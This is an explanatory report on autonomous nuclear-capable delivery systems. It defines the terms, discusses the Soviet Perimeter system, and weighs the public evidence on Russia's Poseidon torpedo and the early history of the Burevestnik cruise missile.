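# Autonomous nuclear-capable delivery systems: which states have or pursue them, and the public evidence

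## What makes a nuclear delivery system autonomous

An autonomous nuclear-capable delivery system is an uncrewed vehicle that can carry a nuclear warhead and selects its actions without an operator for at least part of its journey. Public discussion centres on five programmes: Russia's Poseidon torpedo and Burevestnik cruise missile, North Korea's Haeil underwater drone, China's very large underwater drones and the United States' B-21 bomber. These programmes differ considerably. Poseidon is a single-use weapon, the B-21 is a reusable aircraft, and the nuclear role of the Chinese drones is only a claim. Much of the disagreement about the five programmes is over what the terms mean.

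### Platforms and delivery vehicles

In *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, a study of automation in nuclear forces, Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) distinguish launch platforms from delivery vehicles. A *launch platform* is the submarine, aircraft or ground launcher that releases the weapon, and is normally reusable. A *delivery vehicle* is the bomb, missile, torpedo or drone that carries the warhead from the platform to the target, and is not expected to return.

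States have historically kept crews on their launch platforms, which kept the choice of target and the start of a strike under human control. Delivery vehicles such as missiles have almost never carried people. An uncrewed nuclear bomber would therefore break with past practice in a way that an uncrewed missile does not.

A delivery system is *nuclear-capable* if its owner designed or certified it to carry a nuclear warhead, even when it isn't carrying one. It is *dual-capable* if it can also carry conventional weapons. For example, the American B-2 is a nuclear bomber that flew conventional strikes on Iraq in 2003.

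### Uncrewed, automated, autonomous

Writers often treat three further words as synonyms, though they describe different things.

*Uncrewed* means that nobody is aboard, whether a person or a computer does the steering. The RQ-170, an American stealth drone that crashed in Iran in 2011, had operators on the ground. The *underwater drone*, or uncrewed underwater vehicle (UUV), is the equivalent at sea, and navies call the largest ones extra-large (XLUUV).

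An *automated* system carries out a sequence fixed in advance. An intercontinental ballistic missile is the standard example. After launch, it holds its trajectory and navigates by measuring its own accelerations, and some designs also check their navigation against the stars.

A system is autonomous if, for at least part of its mission, it chooses among actions in response to sensor data without an operator. One example is the XQ-58A Valkyrie, an American combat drone that AI software can fly. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) lists it among the aircraft that the United States is testing as companions to its nuclear platforms.

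The line between the last two is blurry. A missile that sights a star and a cruise missile that compares the ground below with a stored map both use sensors, but they use them to correct errors against a single path that a planner set before launch. An autonomous vehicle can instead go around a line of sonar buoys, slow down, wait or turn back. A vehicle with two or three preset branches falls in between, and reasonable people will classify it differently.

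Autonomy in this sense does not require modern AI. Horowitz and colleagues use the word mainly for older software that follows if-then rules written by engineers, which nuclear forces have used for decades. They doubt that nuclear bureaucracies will be early adopters of machine learning, since an adversary can fool a neural network with doctored inputs and the network can learn things its designers never intended. Rule-based software performs well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones, which is an important weakness for a vehicle that spends a day alone in the ocean.

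Governments have not agreed on what makes a weapon autonomous. The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, applies to weapons in general. It counts a weapon as autonomous if, "once activated, [it] can select and engage targets" without further human intervention, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023). A later edition of the primer notes that international forums have no agreed definition. The US definition is also under revision. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the think tank CSIS.

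The directive's test is too narrow for nuclear delivery. If a crew enters the coordinates of a port into a torpedo, and the torpedo then finds its own way past the patrol ships, it would probably not count as autonomous under the directive, because a person chose the target. But it would still make many choices while carrying a nuclear warhead. The broader sense of "autonomous", making choices in response to sensors, covers this case.

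### The human in the loop

Officials more often describe autonomy by the role a person plays. With a *human in the loop*, a person must make a given decision before the system can proceed. With a *human on the loop*, the system proceeds unless the person watching it steps in. With a *human out of the loop*, nobody can make the decision or step in.

Calling a nuclear delivery system autonomous means little without specifying which decision it makes on its own: the launch, the route, the target or the detonation. Saalman reports that in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for every action critical to informing and executing a decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. The US standard for weapons in general is looser, requiring "human judgment" over the use of force. The Congressional Research Service (2026) explains that a person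 can meet this standard by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy a weapon that then operates autonomously.

A person in the loop may defer to the machine. In 2003, the crews of American Patriot air-defence batteries had the final say over firing, but they shot down two friendly aircraft because they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. The limit on a weapon's autonomy may also lie outside the weapon, where examining the hardware would not reveal it. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and only doctrine and policy make them semi-autonomous.

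### The two classes at issue

Every ballistic and cruise missile flies itself after launch, so a loose definition of an autonomous delivery system covers all nine nuclear-armed states. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004), which obliges states to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists and other non-state actors, is similarly broad. It describes means of delivery as "missiles, rockets and other unmanned systems" specially designed for the purpose. That breadth suits a ban on trafficking, but it cannot identify which states are doing something new, because all nine qualify and missiles have flown themselves for decades.

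Two narrower classes do contain something new.

Reusable uncrewed platforms that carry nuclear weapons differ from missiles, according to Horowitz and colleagues, because a government can send them out on patrol and recover them. A missile in its silo stays in a crew's custody until somebody decides to use it. An uncrewed bomber on patrol would carry a live weapon for hours or days with nobody in physical reach of it. Its government would depend on a radio link and on-board software both to carry out an order and to prevent a strike that nobody had ordered. Designers can program such an aircraft to fly home if the link fails, but Iran still obtained an RQ-170, a US drone. Uncrewed aircraft are attractive because they can stay in the air longer. B-2 crews have flown missions of up to 40 hours, whereas uncrewed aircraft had already flown for 80 by the time Horowitz and colleagues wrote. The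 B-21 is relevant here because the US Air Force has described it as a bomber that might fly with or without a crew.

**Delivery vehicles that do more than go straight to the target.** A vehicle belongs in this class if it travels for hours or days, if it can wait for orders on the way, or if it reacts to defences. Any one of these is enough, and they raise different problems:

- Long travel leaves time for circumstances to change. An intercontinental missile arrives about half an hour after launch. Poseidon, on Horowitz and colleagues' arithmetic, could need more than a day to reach New York. A government might agree to a ceasefire in that time and be unable to call the weapon back.
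- Waiting breaks the connection between launch and attack. If a vehicle can loiter until it receives permission to strike, its launch no longer shows that a strike is under way. Such a vehicle also blurs the line between platform and delivery vehicle, since it patrols like the one and explodes like the other.
- Reacting to defences is where autonomy in the strict sense comes in, because the vehicle has to detect a threat and pick a response. Picking a different target would be a much larger step, and a vehicle could do the first without being able to do the second.

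A long journey does not by itself make a vehicle autonomous. A torpedo that followed a preset course across an entire ocean would be no more autonomous than a ballistic missile. Such a torpedo still belongs in the class because it would carry its warhead unattended for so long, and because a long, contested journey gives its designers a reason to add autonomy.

### Automating the launch order: Perimeter

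Whether a person or a machine orders the launch is separate from how the weapon travels. A state could automate the launch order for ordinary missiles, or build a highly autonomous torpedo that leaves the submarine only on a president's command. News coverage tends to confuse the two issues, usually citing Perimeter, the Soviet system better known as "Dead Hand".

Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, brought the system to public notice in a newspaper article based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated it. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, described the sequence as follows:

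1. In a crisis the general staff sends a message to a radio station in a bunker south of Moscow. The message contains part of the codes that unlock the missiles.
2. Devices at the station register two things: a break in communications with the general staff, and nuclear explosions in the vicinity.
3. If both occur, the station assembles a launch order with complete codes and transmits it through a buried antenna to rocket sites up to 600 miles away.
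4. Communications rockets at those sites record the order and fire themselves. During a flight of about 30 minutes they broadcast it over the missile fields.
5. The nuclear missiles that receive the broadcast launch without any action by their own crews.

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked a rehearsal that looked at the time like a routine test of two missiles launched 40 minutes apart. According to Blair, the first was a communications rocket launched from the Kapustin Yar range. It relayed the launch order to an SS-18, a heavy intercontinental missile, which flew from its silo in Kazakhstan to a test area in Kamchatka.

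How much of the Soviet command-rocket system ran without people is still unclear. Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet missile forces, gave the account in which it is most automatic. He said in a December 1992 interview that a combination of light, radioactivity and overpressure would trigger the command rockets, and that nobody needed to push a button. Asked about a false trigger, such as an earthquake, he replied that the system was off and that Moscow would activate it only in a crisis. The interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull 1995), a collection of testimony gathered for the Pentagon. Blair allowed that a small team might carry out certain mechanical steps.

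Horowitz and colleagues, who compared several such accounts, describe a different last step. After a delay of between 15 minutes and an hour without an order to halt, authority to launch would pass to duty officers in a bunker. In this version, a launch would still require human action, though by fairly junior officers outside the normal chain of command. Two other Soviet witnesses said the military studied the idea and perhaps developed it but never deployed it; they may have meant a fully automatic version.

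The witnesses who describe a working system agree that people had to switch it on, but disagree about whether anyone could refuse to launch at the final step. The evidence supports little more than calling it "semi-automated", the word Reuters used in a 2025 report excerpted by the Carnegie Endowment. The United States had a partial counterpart in rockets that could broadcast launch orders, but The War Zone's *No, The United States Doesn't Have An Automatic "Dead Hand" Trigger* points out that someone had to actively decide to use them.

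Perimeter's current condition is even harder to establish. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, citing a magazine interview with a former Soviet colonel, gives 1985 as the year it entered service, and Blair wrote in 1993 that Russia was still spending heavily on it. On 31 July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, the former Russian president, reminded Donald Trump of the "Dead Hand", as Perimeter is also known. The next day, according to Axios' *Trump orders nuclear submarines closer to Russia "just in case"* (2025), Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines into position. Such exchanges provide no information about how the system works or whether it works at all.

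The Soviet motive is also relevant to the newer weapons. Perimeter was meant to guarantee a *second strike*, which is nuclear retaliation by a state that has already suffered a nuclear attack. Former Soviet officers say it was designed to calm their own leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning if retaliation was certain. Secure second strikes are the usual way to achieve *strategic stability*, a situation in which no nuclear-armed state gains by striking first. Horowitz and colleagues expect the states least sure of their second strike to accept the most risk from automation. The argument is plausible, and Perimeter fits it, but a single secret system is weak evidence for a general rule.

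### Three questions and the public evidence

Three questions separate the cases, and an answer to one of them says little about the others.

- **Does it exist and work?** A speech, a mock-up on a parade vehicle, a successful test and a unit in service are different stages, and governments have reasons to blur them.
- **Does its owner mean it to carry a nuclear warhead?** Having room for one is not enough, because plenty of conventional vehicles are large enough.
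- **What does it decide for itself?** The candidates are its route, its response to defences, the moment of attack and the target, and it may decide some of these and not others. It also matters whether anyone can call it back.

Outsiders have to answer from *open-source evidence*, meaning material that anyone can obtain. It comes in several kinds:

- Official statements, such as speeches, doctrine papers and accounts of tests, record what a government wants others to believe about a weapon.
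- Photographs and video allow analysts to measure a vehicle and identify its propulsion and control surfaces.
- Satellite images reveal construction at test ranges and the movement of the ships and submarines that would carry the weapon.
- Radiation readings from monitoring stations can expose an accident or a leak involving a nuclear-powered vehicle.
- Budgets and contracts indicate whether a state is paying for a programme and, sometimes, what it has asked the builder to deliver.
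- Published intelligence assessments give the conclusions of people with access to secret sources, usually without the sources.
- Technical journals, trade reporting and company announcements fill gaps where governments are silent, and Saalman relies on them heavily for China and India.

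## Poseidon, Russia's nuclear-powered torpedo

Poseidon is an uncrewed, nuclear-powered torpedo that Russia is developing to carry a nuclear warhead across an ocean. It is at least 20 metres long and about 30 times the size of an ordinary torpedo. A submarine would launch it thousands of kilometres from its target. Russia previously called it Status-6, NATO calls it Kanyon, and journalists also call it a drone or an underwater vehicle.

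### From the T-15 to Putin's speech

In the 1950s Soviet designers considered a giant thermonuclear torpedo, the T-15, as an alternative to missiles for delivering heavy warheads. According to 凤凰网's *核弹头+核动力！“波塞冬”鱼雷将成俄军水下反击王牌* (2026), a Chinese translation of an article in the Russian newspaper *Izvestia*, two design bureaus began preliminary studies for Poseidon in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Rubin worked on the vehicle and its submarine in partnership with Makeyev, which specialises in submarine-launched missiles. Work on prototypes started in the mid-2000s, with sea trials from the rescue ship *Zvezdochka* and the experimental submarine *Sarov*.

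Satellite images support part of this history. In *Russia's New Nuclear Weapon Delivery Systems*, Hruby (2019) cites images of shipyard work on the *Sarov* as early as 2007 and of the submarine taking on dummy Poseidons by 2012. Hruby, a former director of the US weapons laboratory Sandia, wrote the review for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit.

The public first heard of the weapon in September 2015, when the Washington Free Beacon, an American news site, described it. That November, Russian television showed Vladimir Putin meeting his senior officers, and viewers could read a chart of "Status-6" over an officer's shoulder. The chart listed the weapon's dimensions, range and speed. It gave the weapon's purpose as hitting economically important targets on an enemy's coast and contaminating large areas so badly that nobody could use them for a long time. Hruby describes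 the broadcast as a suspected intentional leak, in which case the chart's figures deserve about as much trust as figures in a speech.

American officials reported a test launch from the *Sarov* on 27 November 2016. In early 2018 the Pentagon listed a "new intercontinental, nuclear-armed, nuclear-powered, undersea autonomous torpedo" among the weapons Russia was developing in its Nuclear Posture Review, a formal statement of US nuclear policy. The listing shows that the Pentagon judged the programme to exist, but does not establish that the weapon worked.

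Putin confirmed the programme on 1 March 2018, in his annual address to parliament. He said Russia was developing quiet, highly manoeuvrable uncrewed submersibles that could cross between continents at extreme depth and were several times faster than submarines, modern torpedoes and surface ships. He listed carrier groups, coastal fortifications and infrastructure as targets. He also said that engineers had tested the reactor in December 2017, that it was 100 times smaller than a submarine's and that it could reach full power 200 times faster.

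Russian media reported in March 2019 that the submarine *Belgorod* would begin combat duty with Poseidon in 2020 and that a second type, the *Khabarovsk* class, would be operational in 2022. Russia's armament programme called for 32 Poseidons by 2027. Hruby found that Russian sources generally overstated what the new weapons could do and how soon they would be ready. She thought the navy could deploy its first Poseidons in about 2027 at the earliest, a forecast that has held up much better than the official one.

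### How the weapon would work

A submarine would carry several Poseidons in oversized tubes to waters where Russian forces could protect it. A booster engine would push a Poseidon clear of the submarine, and the torpedo's reactor would then start and drive it the rest of the way. The *Izvestia* article describes Poseidon's range as nearly unlimited because a reactor would not run out of energy as quickly as an ordinary torpedo's battery or fuel. In practice, the range would depend on how long the machinery could run without repair.

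Little is public about the reactor. Some of the reports Hruby reviewed describe it as gas-cooled, while others suggest a fast reactor cooled by liquid metal, probably a mixture of lead and bismuth chosen to reduce noise. She thinks Afrikantov, a design bureau of the state nuclear company Rosatom, is working on it.

The published figures come from sources of very different quality:

| Property | Figure | Basis |
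|---|---|---|
| Speed | 100 knots | Russian claim, from the 2015 chart |
| Speed | 60 to 70 knots | Russian press reports since 2018 |
| Speed | about 56 knots | Pentagon estimate, known only second-hand |
| Speed | about 54 knots (100 km/h) | American analyst's estimate |
| Depth | 1,000 m | Russian claim, from the 2015 chart |
| Range | 10,000 km | Russian claim, from the 2015 chart |
| Size | 24 m long, 1.6 m across | Russian claim, from the 2015 chart |
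| Size | 20 to 24 m long, 2 m across | Analysts' measurements from a 2018 Russian video |
| Warhead | 50 to 100 megatons | Early press reports |
| Warhead | 2 megatons | Russian press reports in 2018; Hruby finds it more likely, given the space |

The size is the best supported of these figures, because analysts could measure hardware on a factory floor and compare it with the chart. Hruby considers the depth the most credible of the original performance claims because it stayed the same while other numbers shrank. That is fairly weak evidence, since a false figure could also have stayed the same.

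The sources conflict most on speed, and the gap is larger than it looks because the power a vehicle needs to move through water rises roughly with the cube of its speed. Going from 70 knots to 100 takes about 2.9 times the power, and going from 54 to 100 takes more than six times. A reactor powerful enough for 54 or 70 knots might therefore fall far short of what 100 knots requires.

Hruby attributes the drop from 100 knots to 60 or 70 to the design maturing. The chart's 100-knot figure may also have been exaggerated from the start. In *Killing KANYON* (2018), the naval analyst H. I. Sutton considers 70 knots close to the limit for ordinary torpedo-like objects. A vehicle can go faster by travelling inside a bubble of gas (supercavitation), but observers have seen no equipment for this in the footage of Poseidon. The 100-knot figure still circulates, for example in El Cronista's *Russia moves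 forward with tests of the Khabarovsk submarine* (2026).

The lowest independent estimate of Poseidon's speed is around 100 km/h (54 knots). Dmitry Gorenburg of CNA, an American research group, gave it in *From Poseidon to Kinzhal*, a Kyiv Independent article on the state of Russia's new weapons. A reasonable working range is 54 to 70 knots. No outsider has published a measurement of its speed.

Poseidon's speed also casts doubt on Putin's claim that it is quiet. Hruby expects a vehicle that travels so fast for so long to be noisy and detectable, though hard to stop. Sutton rejects the idea that stealth was the reason for building it, and Gorenburg says it is "not silent or invisible".

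Russian submarine designers have described a slower approach, in which Poseidon would creep towards a port for weeks and speed up only for the last two or three kilometres. They estimate that an American submarine would have to come within about three kilometres to hear it travelling at 55 km/h. Poseidon would then be quiet or fast, but not both at once, and taking weeks rather than two days to arrive would make it a different kind of weapon.

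### What Russia claimed for the October 2025 test

Putin announced a test on 29 October 2025 while visiting wounded soldiers at a Moscow hospital. He said that it had taken place the day before, and he made three specific claims about it:

- A carrier submarine launched the vehicle with a booster engine.
- The vehicle's nuclear power unit then started.
- The vehicle ran on that power for "a certain period of time".

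He said that this combination had succeeded for the first time. The Russian state news agency TASS worded the last claim slightly more strongly, reporting that the reactor had operated for some time "to propel the vehicle". ClickOrlando's *Putin says Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone was tested successfully* (2025) reports that Putin did not say where the test took place or give further details. He therefore did not disclose the distance, speed or depth, or whether "a certain period" meant minutes or hours.

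The October 2025 test was described as the first in which a vehicle left a submarine and continued under nuclear power, so the earlier tests cannot have included this step. The earlier announcements described parts of the weapon, though many readers took them to describe all of it. Putin announced a successful reactor test in 2018. Russian media reported in December of that year that engineers were running the reactor at sea inside the hull of a working vehicle, and Putin said two months later that a key stage of the trials was complete.

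Putin also repeated his claim that nobody can intercept Poseidon, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Putin boasts of new nuclear weapons amid Western sanctions* (2025). The test doesn't support that claim, because it was a short run under reactor power and nobody tried to stop the torpedo.

There is little independent evidence about the test. The accounts by ClickOrlando, TASS and the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, draw on Putin's remarks. Business Day's *Putin keen to show Russia remains a major military power* (2025) notes that few details about Poseidon are confirmed.

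Radiation monitors would be of limited help in confirming a test, even with good coverage. They are best at detecting leaks, and a sealed reactor working properly deep in the Arctic might release nothing that a station on land could detect. A normal reading would therefore be equally consistent with a successful test and no test at all. Underwater listening systems would be more likely to provide conclusive evidence, but their owners rarely publish what they record.

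The announcement is still plausible. Russia has had test vehicles and a submarine to launch them for years, and it is essentially claiming only that the propulsion system works, at least briefly, after a launch at sea. That is a more modest claim than those in the speeches around the announcement.

### *Belgorod*, *Khabarovsk* and the seabed launcher

Four days after the test, on 1 November 2025, the Sevmash shipyard in northern Russia launched the *Khabarovsk*, the first submarine designed from the outset to carry Poseidon. The defence minister, Andrei Belousov, led the ceremony and said the submarine still had to complete sea trials.

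Those trials began on 17 August 2026. *Russia's doomsday submarine sets sail for the first time* (Nilsen, 2026) takes the date from Russian military blogs, because neither the shipyard nor state media had announced the voyage. A photograph from social media shows the submarine under way. BlackSeaNews' *Росія добудувала субмарину «Хабаровськ», яку планують озброїти ядерними «посейдонами»* says the Centre for Analysis of Strategies and Technologies, a Moscow think tank, also reported the departure. This is among the better-supported events in Poseidon's history, because a submarine of this size leaving harbour is easy to photograph and hard to fake.

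Construction of the *Khabarovsk* started in July 2014, more than a year before the television broadcast, and the navy originally expected the vessel in 2020. Its designers used the hull of the Borei class, Russia's newest ballistic-missile submarines, but left out the missile section. It will join the Pacific Fleet, for which Russia is building a dedicated Poseidon base. Work on a sister vessel, the *Orenburg*, began in 2025, and Nilsen could not establish whether work on a third had started.

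The *Belgorod*, which also performs special missions, is the navy's only Poseidon carrier until the *Khabarovsk* enters service. Shipbuilders converted the *Belgorod* from an unfinished cruise-missile submarine. Nilsen writes that the *Belgorod* and surface ships have taken the weapon into open Arctic waters for testing.

Sources disagree about how many Poseidons each submarine carries. Hruby (2019) gives six for the *Belgorod* and eight for the *Khabarovsk*. The Insider's *Russian submarine capable of carrying Poseidon “nuclear super torpedo” goes to sea* (2026) gives four for the *Belgorod* and an unconfirmed six for the *Khabarovsk*. The lower numbers are more recent, and Nilsen also reports six for the *Khabarovsk*. On those numbers, the *Belgorod* and three *Khabarovsk*-class submarines would carry 22. The original plan for 32 assumed four submarines with eight each, so Russia either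 now plans fewer torpedoes, intends to keep some in storage or has another way to launch them.

Poseidon might also be deployed as Skif, a reported version that a submarine or surface ship would place on the seabed in a container, where it would lie dormant until somebody activated it. Hruby found few reports of Skif and could not fully corroborate them, so she left it out of her analysis, but she noted that it would have significant military implications if it existed. Sutton lists it as a variant of Poseidon without saying whether anyone has built one. A Russian designer has reportedly patented such a system, but a patent is weak evidence that a navy will buy it.

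In the *Izvestia* article, Dmitry Boltenkov, a Russian military expert, said that Poseidon can wait on duty, motionless in the ocean, and set off when it receives a signal. He did not mention a container. His remark shows that Russian commentators still describe this as one of the weapon's abilities, but it isn't evidence that anyone has tested it. The signal would also have to reach the vehicle through a lot of seawater, which blocks most radio.

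### Whether a finished weapon exists

In November 2025, a week after the test, Putin gave awards to the scientists behind Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik, and said all plans were on course. The Kyiv Independent took this as an announcement that both weapons were ready to deploy. It also reported that Western analysts had little independently verified information about the operational status of either weapon.

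Later reporting does not indicate that Poseidon was ready for service. On 29 October 2026, a year after Putin's announcement, the *Izvestia* article described a test programme that was still running. Dmitry Kornev, another Russian military expert, thought that the *Belgorod* was probably conducting the tests and would probably finish them before combat units received the weapon. According to the article, the navy was expected to receive the *Khabarovsk* within one or two years, and its experts guessed that the first Poseidons would go on patrol before 2030. The article is useful evidence because *Izvestia* is friendly to the programme and had no obvious reason to play down its progress.

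The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet critical of the Kremlin, says there is no confirmation that Poseidon exists as a finished, deployable weapon. It argues that Russia can test only separate components, because testing the complete system would risk an environmental disaster. This argument is weaker than it seems, because states routinely test missiles without live warheads and accept the result as good evidence that the missile works. Russia could similarly send a Poseidon across a long stretch of ocean under reactor power with a dummy warhead. Unlike an ordinary missile test, this would leave a used reactor that a crew would have to recover or abandon. Russia has not publicly claimed a test on that scale.

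Satellite images, video and two very expensive submarines are strong evidence that Poseidon exists as hardware rather than being a bluff. The only evidence that it works is Putin's account of one short run, and Russia has not publicly demonstrated a full-length journey. No evidence supports calling it a weapon in service.

Some of the scepticism concerns motive. Pavel Podvig, a Geneva-based specialist on Russian nuclear forces, told the Kyiv Independent that Russia introduced its new weapons "to show that Russia could still retaliate". The Insider mentions accusations that a main purpose of the programme was to siphon off state money. A weapon built for either purpose could still work, so neither claim establishes Poseidon's technical status.

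### The warhead and the "radioactive tsunami"

Russia almost certainly intends Poseidon to carry a nuclear warhead. The 2015 chart, the 2018 American review and Putin's own statements all support this. Putin also said in his 2018 speech that the underwater vehicles could carry conventional warheads, which would make Poseidon dual-capable. A conventional version might be useful against a carrier group but would make little sense against a city. Almost all later official descriptions concern the nuclear version.

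The warhead's yield is uncertain. Early press reports gave 50 to 100 megatons. The Soviet Tsar Bomba, the largest bomb ever exploded, yielded about 50. Hruby checked the claim against the space available. The chart showed a warhead compartment 1.5 metres across and 4 metres long, with about a quarter of the volume of the Tsar Bomba, which was 2.1 metres across and 8 metres long. Hruby concludes that the 2 megatons given in later Russian reports is more probable. Her comparison is better evidence against the largest figures than for 2 megatons, since many intermediate yields might also fit.

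Putin added to the uncertainty about Poseidon's yield in October 2025 when he said that its power was well above that of Sarmat, Russia's newest heavy intercontinental missile. Hruby expected Sarmat to carry 10 to 16 warheads with a combined yield of about 8 megatons. A 2-megaton Poseidon would have a higher yield than any one of those warheads but a far lower yield than all of them combined. Putin may have been comparing single warheads, Poseidon's yield may be higher than 2 megatons, or he may have been exaggerating.

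The best-known claim about Poseidon is that it could flood a coast with a radioactive tsunami, but according to The Insider, calculations and modelling rule out a catastrophic tsunami from an underwater nuclear explosion. Dmitry Kiselyov, a presenter on Russian state television, claimed that a Poseidon exploding off Britain could raise a wave big enough to destroy the island. Boltenkov told *Izvestia* in 2026 that the weapon would send a tsunami over everything on an enemy's coast.

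The main physical objection is that the waves weaken as they spread. If an explosion puts energy *E* into waves, they travel outwards in a ring, and at distance *r* each metre of the ring carries *E*/(2π*r*). Wave height is proportional to the square root of energy, so spreading alone makes it fall as 1/√*r*. A wave would therefore lose about two-thirds of its height between 10 and 100 kilometres from the explosion. The great natural tsunamis start when a long stretch of seabed shifts at once. They send much of their energy in one direction, so they keep their height over far greater distances.

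The tsunami stories began when reports gave the warhead a yield of 50 to 100 megatons, which is 25 to 50 times the energy of a 2-megaton warhead. Supporters of the claim have not published a calculation showing that 2 megatons would be enough to cause such a tsunami.

The objection rules out a wave that floods a whole country, but it is much weaker close to the explosion. A 2-megaton warhead in or near a harbour would wreck the port through blast and local flooding, even without a tsunami.

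The weapon's stated aim on the chart was contamination. An explosion in shallow water would throw up radioactive spray and mud that could settle over a port and the surrounding city. In deep water, much more of the radioactivity would stay in the sea. Press reports have often added that a cobalt casing around the warhead would make the fallout last longer, though the weapon could do lasting harm to a coastal city without one. Hruby treats the casing as a possibility, and no official Russian source has confirmed it.

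### What Poseidon would decide for itself

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review called Poseidon an autonomous torpedo, and most press reports have used the same term. The term alone is not evidence that Poseidon does more than follow a preset course.

The idea that Status-6 might use artificial intelligence to evade anti-submarine forces on its way to the target goes back to a December 2016 article by Vladimir Tuchkov in the Russian outlet *Svobodnaya Pressa*. Horowitz and colleagues took up the idea but described the ability as notional and noted that the Russian government had said little about AI in the weapon.

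Sutton disagrees and thinks Poseidon's "operating modes and route planning will likely be simple (read reliable) and relatively direct". In his view, it would survive by going too fast and too deep for its pursuers, so it would have little need for evasive tactics. He reasons that if Russia wants a weapon that still works after a nuclear attack, extra software would add another way for it to fail.

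Neither Tuchkov nor Sutton has seen the software. Tuchkov's article is a single press claim, written before Russia officially acknowledged the weapon. Sutton's view is an inference, but other evidence supports the features it rests on, so it is the better starting point. The weapon's speed also supports his view, for a reason he does not give. Water rushing over a hull at 60 or 70 knots makes so much noise that the vehicle could barely detect its surroundings by sound, and it would struggle to react to them.

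His argument depends on Poseidon being fast and deep enough to evade interception, but its speed and depth are disputed. Existing torpedoes would have almost no chance of catching it at 100 knots and 1,000 metres, but at 54 knots its margin over them is much smaller. Even Boltenkov, who promotes the weapon, concedes that certain torpedoes could in theory catch it with extraordinary luck.

A direct route is also predictable. Sutton proposes that NATO aircraft lay sensors and torpedo-armed mines across Poseidon's likely path, because weapons chasing it would be too slow. If NATO built such barriers, Russia would have a reason to give Poseidon the ability to detect and avoid them. The slow approach that Russian designers have described would create a similar incentive, since a vehicle that spends weeks at sea will meet more ships and obstacles than one that crosses in two days.

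The target matters at least as much as the route. A crew can enter a city's coordinates before launch, so Poseidon needs only to navigate. A carrier group sailing at 25 knots, however, can cover 1,000 nautical miles in 40 hours, and Hruby estimates that Poseidon would take at least that long to reach an American coast. A Poseidon launched at a distant carrier group would need updated information on the way, or it would have to search for the ships and recognise them when it arrived.

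According to some reports, Poseidon has a sonar in its nose for finding ships. Ordinary torpedoes already home in on ships over the last few kilometres, but searching a large area of ocean with a nuclear warhead would be new, and the vehicle might find the wrong ships. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could select its own target, and later Russian accounts of the weapon provide none.

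According to public accounts, people decide whether to launch the submarine version of Poseidon. It must steer itself after launch, but nobody outside the programme has shown that it does more than follow a planned course. If Poseidon can also wait on the seabed or in open water, a person would still send the signal to attack, according to descriptions of that version. There is no public information on what it would do if the signal never came, or if the Russian government changed its mind after launch.

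## Burevestnik, Russia's nuclear-powered cruise missile

Burevestnik ("storm petrel") is a ground-launched cruise missile that Russia is developing to carry a nuclear warhead over intercontinental distances. A small reactor heats the air in its engine, so the missile doesn't depend on a fuel tank. Its Russian designation is 9M730, and NATO calls it Skyfall. Putin announced it in March 2018, in the same speech as Poseidon. According to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*, he described a stealthy, low-flying missile with practically unlimited range and an unpredictable flight path.

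TASS also reports that work began after the United States quit the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited missile defences. Ballistic missiles follow predictable arcs, so interceptors can be placed to meet them, but a cruise missile with enough range could take a long detour and arrive from an undefended direction.

### A jet engine heated by a reactor

An ordinary jet engine takes in air, compresses it, heats it by burning fuel and expels it from the back, which pushes the aircraft forward. A nuclear jet engine works the same way, except that a reactor supplies the heat. The fission of one gram of uranium-235 releases about 80 gigajoules, nearly as much as burning two tonnes of jet fuel. The missile also takes in its air as it flies, so it uses up almost nothing that it carries.

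As with Poseidon, "unlimited range" means only that something else would fail before the reactor ran out of fuel. Étienne Marcuz of the Foundation for Strategic Research, a French think tank, expects fluids such as lubricating oil to limit the range. Jake Hecla and Scott Kemp of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology think hot compressed air would corrode the reactor core.

An open-cycle engine heats air by passing it directly through the reactor core. In a closed-cycle engine, a sealed loop of fluid carries heat from the core to the air. The loop keeps the air clean but adds weight and bulk, and Hecla and Kemp concluded that it would not fit in a missile of this size. The Barents Observer's *Russia readies for Burevestnik test season* (2026) also describes the reactor as probably open-cycle. Both are inferences, since no outsider has examined the engine. If they are right, the missile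 releases some radioactivity whenever its reactor runs in flight.

### Project Pluto

The United States tried the same idea between 1957 and 1964 in Project Pluto. The planned weapon, the Supersonic Low Altitude Missile, would have used a nuclear ramjet, an engine that compresses incoming air using its forward speed instead of a compressor. Engineers ran two test reactors, Tory II-A and Tory II-C, at full power on the ground. The tests showed that a reactor could heat enough air to drive a missile, but no missile was flown.

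The government cancelled the project mainly because intercontinental ballistic missiles had made it unnecessary. They reached their targets much faster, cost less, and didn't spread radioactivity along their route. Officials also considered the nuclear cruise missile too provocative.

Most of these objections also apply to Burevestnik. But American planners in 1964 did not have to worry much about defences against ballistic missiles, whereas Russia cites such defences as its reason for building the weapon. Pluto therefore supports the claim that the engine is feasible, but its cancellation is weak evidence about whether Russia will deploy Burevestnik.

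### The early tests and the Nyonoksa explosion

In November 2017, a Burevestnik took off from Pankovo, a test site on the Arctic archipelago of Novaya Zemlya, and crashed into the Barents Sea after flying 35 kilometres in about two minutes. Russia sent three ships to recover the debris, one of them equipped to handle radioactive material.

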